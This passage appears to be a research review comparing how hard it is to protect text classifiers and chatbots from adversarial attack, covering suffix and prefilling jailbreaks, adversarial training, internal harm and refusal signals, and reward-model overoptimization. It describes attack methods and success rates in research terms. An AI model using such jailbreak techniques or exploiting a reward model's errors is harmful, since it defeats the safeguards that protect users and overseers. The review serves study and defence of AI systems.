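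Chance in training explains some of this noise. In the July 2024 version, Howe and colleagues started from slightly different stages of Pythia's pretraining and from different random values in the classification head. These changes affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold difference in model size, so comparing a single pair of models is weak evidence about whether size helps.

Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models resisted attack better on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that small Qwen2.5 models do well on simple tasks because much of their training text came from larger models. The Qwen2.5 chatbots showed the clearest trend, becoming more robust on StrongREJECT with each increase in size.

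More computing power for the attacker had a steadier effect than model size. Across models and attacks, success rose smoothly with the compute spent. Howe and colleagues fit the relationship with a curve of the form

ρ / (1 − ρ) = *c* × κᵃ

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the model, and *c* and *a* are constants for each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. If *a* were 0.5, an attacker with four times the compute would double the odds, which would raise a success rate of 10% to about 18%. A smaller *a* means that extra compute buys the attacker less. Larger models often had a smaller *a*, but there were exceptions, such as BEAST attacks on Pythia spam filters, where extra compute helped more against the larger models.

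### Adversarial training and the cost of attack

In the final version, Howe and colleagues trained the classifier in each round on 1,000 examples drawn from clean data and a growing pool of attacked texts. They also strengthened the attack each round, because a fixed attack soon stopped working. They trained the largest Pythia model for five rounds and the smallest for 60, so that all sizes received similar amounts of compute.

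Five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate of GCG from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on clean text. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total. They kept any initial lead in robustness but did not widen it.

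Attackers can respond to a better-trained classifier by running the attack for longer. Howe and colleagues therefore measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results for each model size form roughly a straight line, and its slope shows how fast the required attack compute rises with training compute. With a slope of 1, doubling the training compute would force the attacker to double the attack compute. Every slope they found was below 1. If the slope were 0.6, for instance, using 1,024 times as much training compute would force the attacker to use only 64 times as much attack compute.

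The defender trains the model once, while the attacker's compute figure covers a single input and each new input requires another attack, so a slope below 1 doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute than defending. Each slope also describes only one model size. The lines for larger models lie higher, meaning that an attacker needs more compute for the same amount of defense. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but that extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

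### Attacks that differ from those in training

Howe and colleagues found that classifiers of every size trained against GCG suffixes also became more robust to the BEAST attack. They then moved the GCG tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start of the text, training against suffixes did not reliably protect models of any size. They ran this prefix test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the failure occurred across model sizes.

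A real spammer can put odd text anywhere in an email. The low attack success rates after adversarial training therefore measure robustness to only one kind of attack, placed at the end of the email, and the classifiers seem to have learned partly to discount whatever comes there.

The two versions of the paper also give opposite results on whether large or small models benefit more from training on suffixes of random tokens. In July 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that this training alone strongly protected models with more than 100 million parameters against GCG. After four rounds, GCG succeeded against them less than 25% of the time. Against the best of the smaller models, it still succeeded nearly 70% of the time after ten rounds. They found this encouraging and compared it to abilities that appear only in large models. In the final version, the same training cut GCG's success rate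 against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

The final paper does not discuss the reversal, but the tests differed. The July test ran GCG for 10 iterations and the later one ran it for 128, and the random attacks used in training had also changed. The strong transfer in July may therefore have depended on a weak test attack. Extrapolating trends from classifiers to chatbots is risky, since this trend did not hold even among classifiers.

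### Human attackers against a story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) had already tested adversarial training against people who could rewrite the whole text. In its system, a generator continued short excerpts of fan fiction by one sentence. A classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any sentence that seemed to introduce an injury to a character, and the generator then tried again.

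The classifier's training data included about 19,000 attacked texts from three sources: texts that human contractors wrote to fool it, GPT-3 paraphrases of those texts, and texts that contractors rewrote with a software tool. The tool highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a text that fooled the classifier, from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool and from 13 to 26 with it. The remaining failures tended to be less blatant. One of the worst in a sample from the original classifier mentioned a character's lost hand, while one of the worst after training only implied that a father was already dead. But the contractors kept finding failures, and when the researchers attacked the trained classifier themselves, they found some that involved direct injuries.

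This improvement would not have shown up in an ordinary test. With a strict threshold, the original classifier let through 2 of 2,447 injurious texts, and the adversarially trained versions let through 2 or 3. Such a strict threshold was practical because the generator could write another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one. All versions rejected about a quarter of harmless texts, yet readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones. Ziegler and colleagues caution that such strict filtering may not work for other open-ended tasks.

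The contractors wrote both the excerpt and the continuation, so they attacked the classifier alone. Because of the filter bound, the guarded system is at least as robust as they measured, and it may be more robust if its generator would never write some of these texts. The modest gain contrasts with the steep drops that Howe and colleagues later found. Minutes of work and success rates are not directly comparable, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that people who can choose any wording can switch to a new trick, while a suffix attack repeats the same one.

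### Comparing the classifiers with the chatbots

The similarity that Howe and colleagues report between generators and classifiers supports at most a comparison of trends, because the success rates depend on choices that differed between the tasks.

The biggest difference between the chatbots and the classifiers is safety training. The Qwen2.5 chatbots had learned to refuse harmful requests before the experiment began, but the classifiers had only learned their task from clean examples. Howe and colleagues think safety training probably explains why the chatbots became steadily more robust with size. They note that the chatbots' curve resembles those of classifiers after several rounds of adversarial training. So the chatbots may have improved more steadily with size than the classifiers for reasons unrelated to generation.

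Howe and colleagues also varied attack strength between tasks. They ran GCG for ten iterations on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch but for only two on the other three classification tasks, and their table of attack strengths gives no figure for StrongREJECT. They did this to keep the results away from 0% and 100%, where differences between model sizes would disappear. This is reasonable for studying trends, but it means that the success rates depend partly on the attack strength they chose. If GCG succeeds 60% of the time on one task and 30% on another, the gap may only reflect a difference in the number of iterations.

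The chatbots' results also depend on GPT-4o's verdicts, and judges can become less reliable on attacked text. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) found that Llama Guard 3, a moderation classifier, raised almost no false alarms on ordinary exchanges but did much worse at judging attacked ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language models used as judges do not reliably measure adversarial robustness. GPT-4o may have made similar errors, which could have raised or lowered the chatbots' measured success rates.

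The chatbots also received only harmful requests, so the test can't distinguish a model that recognizes harm from one that refuses too much. Before any attack, the smallest chatbot refused about 56% of the requests and the largest about 98%. The attack success rate counts only requests that a chatbot refused at the start, so Howe and colleagues measured it on different sets of requests for the small and large chatbots. The requests that the smallest chatbot refused may have been the most obviously harmful.

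Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only classifiers, so there are no generator results to compare with the slopes below 1 or the failures against prefixes. The only trend that can be compared is the effect of size on models without further adversarial training. The findings from adversarially trained classifiers suggest what to test on chatbots, but they haven't yet been shown to hold for them.

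### A classifier inside the chatbot

Results on classifiers would be more relevant to chatbots if a chatbot's refusals depended on something like a classifier within the network. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a classifier in four safety-trained chatbots with seven to eight billion parameters. They extracted an approximate safety classifier from part of each network to predict whether the chatbot would refuse a prompt.

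The extracted classifiers were evaluated by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most refusals and raises few false alarms. With as little as 20% of the network, they scored above 0.8 for all four chatbots. Such a score is not always impressive, because a classifier that always predicts refusal would score 0.67 if the chatbot refused half the prompts. Llama 2 refused 707 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a set designed to expose excessive refusal, so constant prediction would score 0.83 there. The classifiers also needed more of the network to do well on prompts from a different source than their training data.

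Attacks provide stronger evidence. Prompts that fooled the whole chatbot usually fooled the extracted classifier too. When the classifier included at least half the network, more than 70% of these prompts fooled it in most settings, and more than 95% did for Llama 2. Prompts crafted against the best extracted classifiers also got the chatbot to comply more than 70% of the time for at least three of the four chatbots.

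The most striking result was for Llama 2. When Noirot Ferrand and colleagues aimed GCG at the whole chatbot, it succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 70% when they aimed it at a classifier extracted from half the network. Attacking the classifier also took less than half as long. They attribute the higher success rate to a simpler goal, since an attack on the classifier only has to change the decision to refuse. The direct attack usually tries to make the chatbot begin with one particular agreeable sentence, although the chatbot could comply in many other ways.

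The other chatbots had less room for such a gain, because direct attacks already worked well on them:

| Chatbot | Direct attack success, AdvBench | Direct attack success, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22% | 12% | 42% |
| Gemma | 62% | 67% | 4% |
| Granite | 91% | 88% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 | 94% | 88% | 18% |

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, and added harmless versions of them. Llama 2 resisted direct attacks best but also refused far more harmless prompts than the other models. But Gemma refused the fewest harmless prompts and still resisted attacks better than Granite and Qwen2.5, so excessive refusal doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness.

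An attack counted as successful here if the chatbot stopped refusing, even if its answer was useless, so fewer than 70% of requests may have produced working instructions. Even so, the gap between 22% and 70% affects any comparison of robustness levels. A generator may look more robust than a classifier only because the standard attack on generators has an awkward goal. The low figure for Llama 2 was partly due to the attack's weakness, and the same could be true of the results for the Qwen2.5 chatbots that Howe and colleagues tested with GCG.

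### One model as generator and judge

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a direct comparison by using the same model as both generator and classifier. Vicuna, a small open chatbot, answers a request. A second copy of Vicuna, with no additional training, then reads the request, the answer or both, and labels them harmful or not harmful.

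Brown and colleagues added GCG suffixes, aimed only at the generator, to 100 harmful requests. Vicuna answered 95 of them, but it flagged every one when asked to judge the same requests with the suffixes attached. Llama 2 answered 45, and only one or two got through once Llama 2 also judged the answers. Brown and colleagues conclude that these suffixes make a model write harmful text without damaging its ability to recognize such text.

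However, the judges may have reacted to the strange suffix and not to the harmful request in front of it. When suffixes trained against Vicuna were attached to 100 harmless requests, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them, and GPT-4 flagged 68. Vicuna also flagged 91 harmless requests that carried only the plain suffix from which GCG begins its search. Flagging the suffix still stops the attack, but it would not help against a jailbreak in ordinary prose.

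The judge also had an advantage in these tests because the suffixes were not designed to fool it. Brown and colleagues next designed adaptive attacks. In one, they trained a suffix to fool the judge and told the generator to copy it into its answer. Vicuna then answered 67 of the 100 requests, and a judge that read only the answers let all 67 through. The Llama 2 judge let through 21 of 23. Vicuna had failed 95 times without a judge, but the drop to 67 came entirely from the generator, which complied less often when it also had to copy the suffix. Judges that read the request along with the answer did better, letting through 21 of 80 answers from Vicuna and 6 of 48 from Llama 2.

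Brown and colleagues report that general models used this way withstood attacks better than dedicated moderation filters. But a later comparison, *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), found that robustness depends on the task.

They also attacked a judge that read only the request, with a single suffix meant to fool both copies. This shows how the same model fares in each role on the same attacked requests. They tried three ways of training the suffix, with these results for Vicuna:

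| How the suffix targeted the two roles | Requests misjudged as safe, of 100 | Requests answered, of 100 | Requests that got past both, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of its tokens for each role | 95 | 61 | 59 |
| All tokens, alternating between roles | 54 | 40 | 18 |
| All tokens, both roles at once | 69 | 81 | 57 |

Vicuna failed more often as a judge than as a generator with two of the three suffixes, which is not what we would expect if classification were easier to protect. It failed less often as a judge only when the suffix targeted both roles at once. These failure rates are not worst cases for either role, because each suffix is a compromise between two goals, and Brown and colleagues say that stronger attacks probably exist. They also counted any answer without typical refusal words as harmful, which may overstate the generator's failures. If so, a stricter count would make the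 judge look even weaker by comparison.

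## Why generation may be harder to protect, and where it may be easier

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field's move from classifiers to language models has made robustness harder to define, achieve and evaluate. Vicuna's poor results as a judge don't settle whether classifiers or generators are harder to protect.

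### One rule and two lists of errors

Suppose a school offers pupils a chatbot that may give hints on maths exercises but must not give away the answers. One exercise is to solve 3*x* + 7 = 22, and the answer is 5. The school could put a classifier in front of the chatbot to label each message as a request for a hint or a request for the answer. The classifier can make two errors:

- It labels a request for the answer as a request for a hint.
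- It labels a request for a hint as a request for the answer.

The school could instead train the chatbot to follow the rule without a filter. The chatbot can go wrong in more ways:

- It gives the answer.
- It gives the answer in disguise, as "the number of fingers on one hand".
- It says that it can't give the answer, then works through the exercise to the last line.
- It refuses to give a hint.
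- It gives a wrong hint.

Anyone who knows the right labels can count the classifier's errors. The chatbot's possible errors can't be listed in full, and it is sometimes unclear whether a reply counts as one. For example, if a pupil tricks the chatbot into replying that *x* is 6, the chatbot has broken the rule, but the pupil has gained nothing.

### Harm has no exact test

Someone attacking a classifier can directly optimize the model's loss, a formula for how wrong its output is. Nobody has such a formula for how harmful an answer is, so automated attacks on generators usually just try to make the model begin its answer with an agreeable sentence. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find better jailbreaks than automated searches do, for example by inventing personas or spreading a request over a conversation. The lack of strong automated attacks also hurts defenders, because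 adversarial training needs a steady supply of them.

Evaluation is also less reliable, because researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack worked. If a developer filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, the defense can get a near-perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful texts. Rando and colleagues also point to trivial successes, such as getting a chatbot to repeat harmful text the user just typed.

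The variety of possible bad outputs makes generators harder to protect, but it also makes those outputs harder for a classifier to catch. If the school uses a classifier to check the chatbot's replies, that classifier has to recognize "the number of fingers on one hand" as the answer 5. Even though it chooses between only two labels, it has to detect the answer however the chatbot words it.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that jailbreaks are a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers. A chatbot must never explain how to build explosives, whatever anyone asks, whereas whether a classifier should output "guacamole" depends on the image. They respond that the chatbot's rule is hard to define or check because the same knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of harmless-looking questions. Limiting attackers to short suffixes, as Howe and colleagues did,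 could make the problem more tractable, but the field has mostly avoided such limits.

### An early lapse shapes the rest of the answer

A generator chooses each token based on what it has already written, so a response that begins with "Sure, here is" is likely to continue with whatever the user asked for. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response.

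The chatbot version of Llama 2 began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the same requests, but to only 2% when its response was started for it with "I apologize, but I cannot". Base models have already learned how to continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed on ordinary requests just by making those opening words likely.

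A simple calculation shows the danger. Let *h* be a harmful answer to a prompt *x*, with *h*₁ as its first token. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

Training can bring the left side to zero by reducing only the first factor on the right. If the second factor is still close to 1, an attacker who supplies *h*₁ gets the rest of the response. Supplying the start of a response is called prefilling. Anyone who runs an open model can do it, and some commercial interfaces have also allowed it. GCG suffixes achieve something similar indirectly.

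Ordinary training rarely corrects this. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once these reliably begin with a refusal, it hardly ever penalizes what the model would write after a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples, many of which contain up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. The table shows how often each attack led to a harmful answer before and after this training.

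| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, on the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Prefilling nearly stopped working, which supports the explanation. GCG still succeeded almost a fifth of the time, so shallow training can't be the only weakness.

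#### Later work on the depth of safety training

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training concentrates on the opening of a response. The standard loss pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token, so the push is 0.99 for a token at 1% but only 0.05 for a token at 95%. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict the rest fairly well, so it has little left to learn. Their proof assumes that *p* approaches 1, but they measured values around 0.5, so the real effect is weaker than in the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive training signal from many parts of the response.

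Lyu and colleagues also showed that when they inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal, models could continue it with more harmful text, even after a long stretch of refusing. The attacker must be able to write into the response, which ordinary chatbot users usually can't do. But the result means that protecting more of the opening would not solve the problem.

Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly models suppress unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the response, and reports that its training method raised the average across three models from 3.3 to 9.0.

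*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead makes the generator classify before it replies. The model writes an assessment of the conversation, makes a decision and then answers. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. An attacker who flips the decision can therefore affect the reply, although the training also made the reply itself harder to turn harmful.

### Recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate

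A chatbot that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it and answered anyway. To tell these cases apart in three open chatbots, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared each model's internal vectors at the last token of the user's request with those at the last marker that chat software adds after it.

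At the end of the request, the vectors grouped mainly by harmfulness. Most of the harmful requests that the chatbot answered were closer to the harmful requests it refused than to harmless ones. After the markers, the vectors grouped mainly by whether the chatbot would refuse. Leaving out the markers also reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 refused from 96% to 59%.

Zhao and colleagues then extracted a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the first point. They extracted a "refusal direction" in the same way from refused and answered requests at the second point. Adding either direction to the model's internal vectors can make it refuse a harmless request, so this test alone doesn't distinguish the two directions.

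They separated the two by adding a question to each request, which the chatbot had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changes the chatbot's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly makes it more likely to use words of refusal.

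This shows how a model can classify a request correctly and still comply. The signal of harm is only one influence on the first words of the response, and an attack can block its effect or outweigh it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied prefilling, the simplest case, mostly in small models. The forced opening of the response comes after the request, so it can't change what the model has already computed about the request. Models without safety training continued the opening in much the same way, which suggests that ordinary text continuation explains most of the attack's success.

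#### Jailbreaks work in different ways

Other jailbreaks do change how the model represents the request. Zhao and colleagues found that suffixes and prompt templates mainly lowered the refusal signal, sometimes leaving the harm signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the model represent the request as harmless. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found three patterns in Llama 3.1:

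- Role-play prompts suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal.
- Requests that another model had reworded suppressed the harm signal but not the refusal signal.
- Requests disguised as code suppressed both.

The reworded requests succeeded although the refusal signal was active, so these signals don't fully determine what a chatbot does.

The harm signal often returned once the model began to write, strongly for role-play and reworded requests and moderately for those disguised as code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally precede a chatbot's reply into the middle of harmful answers, and likewise found that the harm signal there grew clearer as the answers got longer. A response can therefore contain evidence of harm that the prompt did not reveal, which is one reason to check outputs as well as inputs.

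The separation between detecting harm and refusing also appears outside ordinary English conversations. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detected harm in a shared way across languages but refused more often in some languages than in others. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused less often when a request involved a tool call, although the harm could still be read from inside the models.

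Recognizing harm and refusing are still connected, but the connection varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that refusal in OLMo-3, an open model, depends on a narrow signal of harm and bypasses most of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. Removing the refusal direction ended its refusals but barely affected its moral judgments. Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content, though the main causal test covered only OLMo-3. The classifiers that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues extracted predicted refusals, so they may capture the decision to refuse better than the recognition of harm.

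Chua and colleagues tried to close the gap by training models to activate both signals together on harmful text. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell by more than three quarters in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and neither model refused more harmless requests. Adaptive attacks may do better. Rando and colleagues warn that similar methods seemed to detect adversarial images until newer attacks defeated them.

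### Staying helpful over long conversations

The school's chatbot must solve equations well enough to give good hints while refusing to reveal the answers. The same weights do both, so training it to refuse can make it teach worse. Developers can retrain a separate classifier without changing the chatbot. They can also reduce the classifier's false alarms by adjusting its threshold, a setting most generators lack.

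The conflict appears when models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2 often refused harmless requests that it represented internally as harmless. Its refusals had become sensitive to something other than harm, perhaps alarming words. Better protection can come with little loss of general performance, though. After the recovery training by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2's win rate against a reference model on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

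Long prompts and conversations give attackers more opportunities. Rando and colleagues cite attacks that weaken safeguards with very long inputs and others that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. A pupil could ask for a hint about each step until the hints add up to the answer, with each reply becoming part of the text that the chatbot continues. A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss this, and one that reads the whole conversation is exposed to the same long input as the chatbot.

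### Early attacks failed against aligned chatbots

A generator can also look robust because the attacks on it are weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used two automated text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens, to try to make language models produce short toxic phrases. The stronger attack, ARCA, succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no chat training, and 61% against a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to be safe. It succeeded only 8% of the time against Vicuna, which had some safety training.

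ARCA achieved these results with the attacker's tokens placed after the user's question. When the tokens came before the question, the success rate against LLaMA fell to 2%. An automated attack may therefore gain little from extra room in a conversation if that room is far from the reply.

Carlini and colleagues then tested the attacks on problems known to have solutions. They had used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2 produce certain rare tokens. ARCA solved only 11% of these tests, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. An attack that fails most solvable tests can't show that Vicuna is robust. Attacks through images, whose pixels can change gradually, succeeded every time against the multimodal models they tested. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would also break aligned models.

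GCG soon confirmed this on both Vicuna and Llama 2. It changed the attack's goal as well as the search method. Carlini and colleagues tried to make the model produce a specific toxic phrase after an innocent conversation, while GCG only has to make the chatbot begin its reply to a harmful request by agreeing to help.

The newer figures also vary between studies. For GCG against Llama 2 on AdvBench, Qi and colleagues measured a success rate of 65.6%, while Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured 22%. Differences in how long the attacks ran and how the researchers scored them may explain much of this gap. The gap is larger than many of the differences people want to measure between classifiers and generators.

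### What an attacker still needs

A spammer only has to change one label, while someone jailbreaking a chatbot for instructions needs an answer correct and complete enough to use. Evaluations often miss this difference because they count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues counted a response as toxic if it contained the target phrase, and one such response from Vicuna contained profanity directed at the user, followed by a statement that it was only kidding. In another test, an altered image led a model to give advice on getting away with murder, but they considered the advice poor. They expect more capable models to give better advice, so the protection that poor answers provide may shrink as models improve.

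The length of an answer protects a generator only if the generator can recover partway through. Carlini and colleagues observed that a model that begins harmfully tends to continue without further help from the attacker. But if training gives a chatbot a 2% chance of returning to a refusal after each sentence, a harmful answer of 50 sentences has a 36% chance of being completed. If the chance of recovery is 10% per sentence, only about one such answer in 200 is completed. A classifier that reads a text once has only one chance to classify it correctly. The generator loses its advantage if the attacker needs only the first few sentences.

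A visible score can make classifiers easier to attack. If a change of wording lowers an email's spam score from 0.97 to 0.91, the spammer knows to keep it, even though the label is still "spam". A chatbot that gives the same refusal to two versions of a request provides no such clue. But this difference depends on what the attacker can see. Many filters show only that they blocked a message, while anyone who runs an open generative model can read the probability that its reply will begin by agreeing and use that as a score.

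Small classifiers may also lack the knowledge to recognize harm. For example, a filter can't judge a request in a language it can't read, even if the chatbot behind it answers fluently. Zhao and colleagues found related evidence when they used 200 example requests to turn each chatbot's own harm signal into a classifier and compared it with Llama Guard 3. The table shows how many successful jailbreaks were detected by Llama Guard 3, then by the chatbot's own signal.

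| Chatbot | Suffixes | Persuasion | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 42% | 76% / 100% |
| Llama 3 | 99% / 91% | 7% / 65% | 50% / 100% |
| Qwen2 | 98% / 100% | 18% / 75% | 91% / 54% |

The chatbot's own signal did much better on persuasion but worse on Qwen2's prompt templates. Llama Guard 3 has eight billion parameters, about as many as the chatbots, so its size can't explain its misses on persuasion. The table shows that a dedicated classifier can miss harm that a chatbot represents internally, but it doesn't show that small classifiers fail because they lack knowledge. No one had designed these jailbreaks to fool either detector.

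### Difficulty and measurement

Some of these reasons are problems of measurement that would disappear with a perfect judge of harm and a search that always found the best attack. The judge would settle whether a wrong or partial answer counts as a success. With the search, ARCA's failures could no longer be mistaken for robustness, and GCG's awkward objective would be unnecessary. Weak automated attacks also make models harder to protect, because developers need strong attacks for training.

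A visible score would no longer affect the worst case, since the search would succeed without it, but it would still reduce the effort real attackers need. Generators, and any classifier that has to read the same text, would still struggle with long conversations and the endless ways to disguise text.

Generators would still be harder to protect because they must stay helpful and because an early lapse makes further lapses more likely. Attackers would still need a usable answer from a generator, and a classifier that lacked the knowledge to recognize some kind of harm would still miss it. Generators could also still recognize a harmful request but fail to refuse it. Classifiers don't have this problem, because they only have to output the label once they recognize the harm.

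## Reward models under optimization

A reward model has to be robust to the generator it helps to train. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the generator writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. These scores are the algorithm's only information about quality. If the reward model overrates flattering answers, the generator becomes more flattering, without any intent to deceive.

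*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the generator being trained as an adaptive adversary, because its search responds to the scores of the reward model it exploits. The attack is black-box, but the scores are visible, and a training run can collect tens of thousands of them. Unlike someone writing a jailbreak, the generator controls only the response, while the developer chooses the prompts.

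### How training amplifies a scoring error

Developers often penalize the generator for drifting away from its starting point. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the usual objective, which training tries to maximize:

E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *R*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, π is the generator in training, and π₀ is the generator before training. The KL divergence is the average, over responses written by π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the response to π₀'s. It is zero if training has not changed the generator. Both terms are averaged over prompts from a training distribution *P*, and a larger β penalizes drift from π₀ more heavily.

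The generator that maximizes this objective gives each response the probability

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*R*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. To see why, call this distribution *Q*. For each prompt, the objective works out to β log *Z*(*x*) − β × KL(π ‖ *Q*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals *Q*.

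Suppose two responses deserve the same score, but the reward model overrates one by 2 points. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the overrated response against the other by exp(2/0.5) = e⁴, about 55. If the generator originally produced the overrated response once for every 1,000 times it produced the other, after training it produces the overrated response about 55 times for every 1,000. With β = 0.25, the factor is e⁸, about 2,981, and the overrated response becomes about three times as common as the other.

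A filter with the same blind spot would do less damage, because it would let the bad response through without making it more common. But if a reward model overrates all responses to a prompt by 2 points, training is unaffected because *Z*(*x*) cancels the error, whereas the same shift in a filter's scores could move harmful texts past its fixed threshold.

In practice, training stops before it reaches this optimum. Many of the experiments below also set β to zero, so little besides the length of training limits the drift.

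### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing a generator too far against an imperfect reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized generators against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

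In one set of experiments, they used the proxy to pick the best of *n* responses. The gain in gold score followed

gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and would be gone when *d* reaches 5. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with *b* × log *d* in place of *b* × *d*. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions successfully for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a generator on preferences without a separate reward model.

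Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a smooth improvement in robustness. This trend is more regular than the effect of size that Howe and colleagues found in classifiers, but it describes the average quality of optimized responses, while Howe and colleagues counted successful attacks. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given amount of drift and worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for generators capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs were not.

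More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If *K* is large enough and nothing else changes, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 25%. The formula also tells developers to let *K* grow no faster than log *M*, since any further drift mostly exploits the proxy's errors.

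### Training a generator to find the errors

Bukharin and colleagues used a method called Adv-RM to search deliberately for reward model errors that ordinary training exposes only by accident. They trained a generator, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to write responses that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. Responses with such a large gap between the two scores were usually bad.

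The attacks targeted three of the best reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. An attack succeeded if the target model preferred the attacking response to another response but an independent evaluator preferred the other. The table shows the success rates according to human annotators, who judged about 50 pairs per method, and two language models.

| Reward model | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
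|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

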